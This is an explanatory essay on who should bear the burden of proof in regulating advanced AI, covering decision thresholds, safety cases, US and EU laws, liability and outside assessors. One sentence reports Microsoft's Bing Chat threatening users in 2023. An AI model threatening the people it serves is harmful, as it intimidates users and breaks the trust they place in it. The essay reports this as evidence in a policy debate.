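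Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, puts "beyond reasonable doubt" at more than 99% certainty and gives figures of 90%, 95% and 99.8% for the conviction judges need in continental European civil law. The most extreme versions of the precautionary principle require 100%. Kaivanto also points out that whether precaution is justified depends on the specific measure, because the consequences of error differ between measures. For the same reason, whether there is enough evidence to regulate AI depends on the regulation proposed.

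Critics often say that making developers prove safety first fails a cost-benefit test. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* replies that the costs of acting early, such as adding safeguards after a worrying test, are often additive, whereas harm in a complex system can grow out of proportion to its cause. This is a good reason to think that acting too late may do more harm than acting too early, but it does not show how much more.

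### Red, amber and green lights

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which radar engineers and psychologists developed for separating real signals from noise, to work out when a regulator should act without waiting for more evidence. Suppose a test gives each AI system a danger score. Safe systems score 0 on average and dangerous ones score *d*, with the same normal spread around both averages. If scores are measured in standard deviations, *d* shows how well the test tells the two kinds apart. The regulator should restrict any system that scores above

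*x*\* = *d*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*,

where ln is the natural logarithm and *K* is the expected cost of wrongly restricting divided by the expected cost of wrongly releasing. Each expected cost is the cost of the error multiplied by the probability of the state in which it could occur.

When *K* is very small, the cut-off is so low that almost every system would exceed it, and the regulator should show a red light without waiting for the score. When *K* is very large, almost no system would exceed the cut-off, and the regulator should show a green light. For values in between, the score could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends an amber light, "wait and monitor".

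Better tests widen the amber range. Suppose "practically every system" means that at least 99% of safe systems would exceed the cut-off, and "practically no system" means that at least 99% of dangerous ones would fall below it. If *d* is 1, the light is amber for any *K* between about 0.06 and 17. If *d* is 0.1, the range is only 0.79 to 1.27, so even a modest difference between the expected costs decides the outcome.

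Two ministers choosing between Permit and Gate put the probability of the Catastrophic state at 10% and 2%. Both give the Harmful state 20%, and for this purpose any system outside the Catastrophic state counts as safe. For the more worried minister, the expected cost is 36 for wrongly restricting and 70 for wrongly releasing, so *K* is 0.51. For the other, the expected costs are 42.4 and 14, so *K* is about 3. With a test as poor as *d* = 0.1, the more worried minister sees a red light and the other a green light, and the test result would not change either decision.

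If *d* is 1, both see amber, but they still disagree about any score between −0.2 and 1.6, which includes the average scores of both kinds of system. If *d* is 3, they disagree only about scores between 1.3 and 1.9, where fewer than one in ten systems of either kind would fall. A good enough test can therefore bring the ministers to the same decision about most systems. Conversely, Kaivanto expects that if people stop trusting the science, some will demand that AI be shut down and others that all restrictions be lifted.

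An amber light does not determine whether a system may be sold while the regulator waits. Kaivanto proposes regulatory sandboxes, where a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a small scale so that a mistake does less damage. But Kaivanto considers sandboxes unsuitable for general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses or credibly estimate the loss from each error. Opposing interest groups would also dispute every number in the decision model. For the systems that worry governments most, the theory identifies which quantities matter but does not determine whether those systems may be sold in the meantime.

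### The default each method implies

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) presents the legal default as a choice between a red light, which requires innovators to get permission, and a green light, which does not, with many hybrids in between. The decision methods compared so far also imply defaults, even when their supporters do not mention a burden of proof.

| Method | Choice before new evidence | What would change it |
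|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | Ruling out the Catastrophic state |
| Minimax regret | Gate | Ruling out both the Harmful and the Catastrophic states (to Permit), or the Benign state (to Halt) |
| Expected value | Permit if *p* starts at 2%, Gate if it starts at 10% | Moving *p* across 5.6% |
| RDM and info-gap theory, with a requirement of 100 | Gate | Mainly a different requirement |

Maximin places the whole burden of proof on developers and sets a standard they cannot realistically meet, because a fallible test can never rule out a state. Minimax regret places a similar burden on everyone who opposes Gate. If supporters of a ban could rule out the Benign state, Halt's largest regret would be 150 and Gate's would be 200, so Halt would become the minimax-regret choice. In the RDM and info-gap examples, Gate reaches 100 wherever Permit does, so the argument shifts from how dangerous AI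 is to what result the government should insist on.

The expected-value method sets no fixed burden of proof. Anyone may offer evidence, and the government changes policy when *p* crosses a threshold. But the government needs a prior, the probability it assigns before seeing the evidence. The prior has much the same effect as a burden of proof because it determines the policy when the evidence is weak. A government that starts at 2% keeps Permit until someone produces evidence of danger, while one that starts at 10% keeps Gate until someone produces evidence of safety.

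A legislature has reason to specify in law who bears the burden of proof, even if its members favour expected-value methods. They may never agree on a prior, but they can vote on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and developers will then know the rule before they invest. The drawback is that a fixed default that suited one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

### Whether a high bar for regulation is fair

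In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and called for an approach based on evidence and science. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Their July 2025 article in *Science* developed the case for evidence-based policy and added that policy should speed up the gathering of evidence as well as respond to it.

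Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position through their principle that the state should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. On this view, even a government that maximises expected value bears the burden of proof, because it must justify a restriction in terms the restricted developer could accept, and a disputed probability does not do that. But people outside the company can ask for a justification too. If a release puts them at risk without their consent, they may reasonably reject the developer's optimistic estimate. The principle therefore favours developers much more clearly when the possible harm falls on willing users than when it could fall on everyone.

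Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high bar for regulation leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is biased:

- Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.
- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases persist.
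- A disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.
- Researchers may look for benefits more than harms. In 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, values related to performance greatly outnumbered ethical principles and users' rights.
- The companies that regulation would affect carry out or pay for much of the research.

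Some of these biases have more force than others. The Challenger example is strong because nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The survey of papers is weaker evidence about the present because it ends in 2019, and much of the research on dangerous AI capabilities is more recent.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped to run that campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The precedent gives governments a reason to be suspicious when a company that profits from delay asks for more research. It is less useful for judging whether AI is dangerous. By the mid-1960s the tobacco industry was disputing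 strong scientific evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas researchers who have nothing to gain from delay also disagree about the evidence on AI catastrophes.

### Rules that produce evidence

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which can require the information needed to understand the risk better.

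Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. One is for governments to set up institutes that study AI risks. Nine are for developers to register their most advanced models or document matters such as risk assessments, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Two would give these documents consequences, one by making them available to the public and the other by letting courts compare a developer's practices with those of its peers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed this comparison. The other three goals are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and report incidents.

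Several of these goals, such as incident reporting, are also among Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience measures. Their principle about freedom gives little reason to oppose these goals. A developer can reasonably object to a ban based on a disputed forecast, but its objection is weak if it complains of missing evidence that only it could supply.

Critics say the 15 goals would burden developers and lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to meet the most demanding goals, and that if heavier rules follow, it will be because people found the information persuasive. The second reply is convincing, but the first shows only that the goals suit large companies.

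Rules that produce evidence have drawbacks, so they are worth having only if the evidence might change a decision. In the worked example, with *p* at 10%, a reporting rule that caused a loss of 2 units would just break even if it helped auditors cut their miss rate from 40% to 37%. A cut from 70% to 67% would gain nothing by itself. The strongest argument for the rule at that stage is that it may start a much larger improvement.

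### Safety cases

A government that wants more than documents can require a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, and British regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. An AI developer might start with the claim that a model will not help novices make biological weapons. The developer would then divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks certain knowledge and that its safeguards block certain requests. It would explain why the evidence supports each one, and a reviewer could then look for the weakest step in the argument.

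A safety case requires the developer to identify the dangers and persuade the regulator that it has dealt with them, whereas a checklist requires the regulator to know in advance which tests matter. Using a safety case makes sense when the developer understands the system better than the regulator does.

British safety regulation also supplies a standard, under which a company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The company must adopt further precautions unless their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This deliberately favours too much precaution over too little. Suppose "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, and *p* is 2%. Moving from Permit to Gate has an expected cost of 62.4 in the Benign state and an expected benefit of 34 in the other two states. Gate fails an ordinary expected-value test, but the British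 standard requires it because the cost is less than twice the benefit.

OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Under the guidelines, a colleague looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and any of the senior leaders conducting the review can veto the run, according to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

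Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI developers and researchers use safety cases. In other industries, engineers build the argument from the start of a system's development and maintain it until they retire the system. In AI, authors usually write it after the model is built, and argue that the model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not merely because the test flights did not crash.

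They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company wanted to do anyway. One AI example they examine attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument to connect the two. AI also lacks the kind of industry standards that a car maker can use to work out what its safety case has to show.

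OpenAI's September guidelines partly answer these criticisms. They apply during training, before there is a finished model to test, and the dissenting report is a sensible precaution against safety that exists only on paper. But the leaders who hold the vetoes work for OpenAI. The company produces the evidence, decides how strong it must be and chooses what to do if it is inconclusive. A safety case shifts the burden of proof in the legal sense only when someone outside the company can reject it.

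### Where the law puts the burden

Most existing laws on advanced AI require developers to produce evidence but allow release when the evidence is inconclusive. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The dates and duties below for these three states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The status of the federal bill comes from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

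| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What developers must do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties taking effect in stages | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Release is allowed, but the European Commission can later demand restrictions or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days | Release is allowed |
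| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Release is allowed |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028, in addition to duties like those in the other two states | Release is allowed |
| MONITOR Act (US Senate) | Proposed | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | No release without approval |

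The EU AI Act reverses the burden on one point. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a developer who disagrees must argue that it does not. The stricter duties apply in the meantime. Under the Act's timetable, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

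Newsom's record illustrates the common ground on evidence. A year after rejecting SB 1047, he signed SB 53, which requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but not to prove that a model is safe. The law leaves much of the judgement to the companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out one process by which the company assesses its own risks under both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The effect of such laws will depend on how closely officials check what companies submit. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI governance around the world.

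Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would change the default by requiring prior approval, as with medicines, which would bring American law much closer to Gate. Its strictness would depend on the standard for approval. The burden of proof would stay roughly where it is now if the agency had to approve every model unless there was clear evidence of danger, but the law would impose something like Halt if the agency could approve only models whose safety was beyond doubt.

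A power to block releases is weaker than prior approval, because a model can go on sale unless officials act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a version of this power in September 2026. Their draft, which has not become law, also included a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws.

Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under negligence law, an injured person has to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they only have to prove that the company's product or activity caused the harm. The developer can release a system without proving anything to a regulator, but it pays if the system does damage, so it has a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers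 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer.

Proving the cause can still be difficult, especially if a criminal used several models or the developer holds the only records. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

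Strict liability suits the Harmful state better than the Catastrophic one. A company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so if it could pay for only a tenth of the damage, it would have the same financial incentive to prevent it as if the damage were a tenth as large. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to sue in. So if a government wants developers to bear the burden of proof for the Catastrophic state, it has to impose that burden before release.

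### Who holds the evidence and who can pay for it

Courts and legislatures often place a burden on the party with better access to the facts. In AI, that party is the developer, which holds the model, the training records and the usage logs. But a company that expects its records to count against it may avoid making them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers reporting possible design faults by email, because the emails may later help an opponent in court. A duty to document risks removes the advantage of staying silent, though a company can still choose tests that are likely to give favorable results.

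Outside assessors can reduce that problem if they have enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosures and publication rules. They are still voluntary, and the assessed company usually has some control over what the public learns. METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic appeared with most of its most informative evidence redacted. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls for a law requiring every company to accept independent monitors.

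Because evidence is expensive to produce, a heavy burden of proof might leave advanced AI to a few large companies, which is one of the outcomes that supporters of resilience fear. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could force a start-up or a university laboratory out of the field. New York limits its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small developers, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a small company could release a model as capable as a large one's. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computing power or cost for process rules, arguing that a badly placed threshold would at worst cause some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake would do more damage in a law that required prior approval.

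Governments can lower the cost of proof by producing some of the evidence themselves. Confirming that an audit has a very low miss rate takes hundreds of dangerous test models. Few developers could afford to build that many, and it would be wasteful for each to build its own set. A public institute could build one set and use it to measure every auditor's miss rate. It could also choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers' revenue, so that an auditor's next contract would not depend on the company it had just examined.
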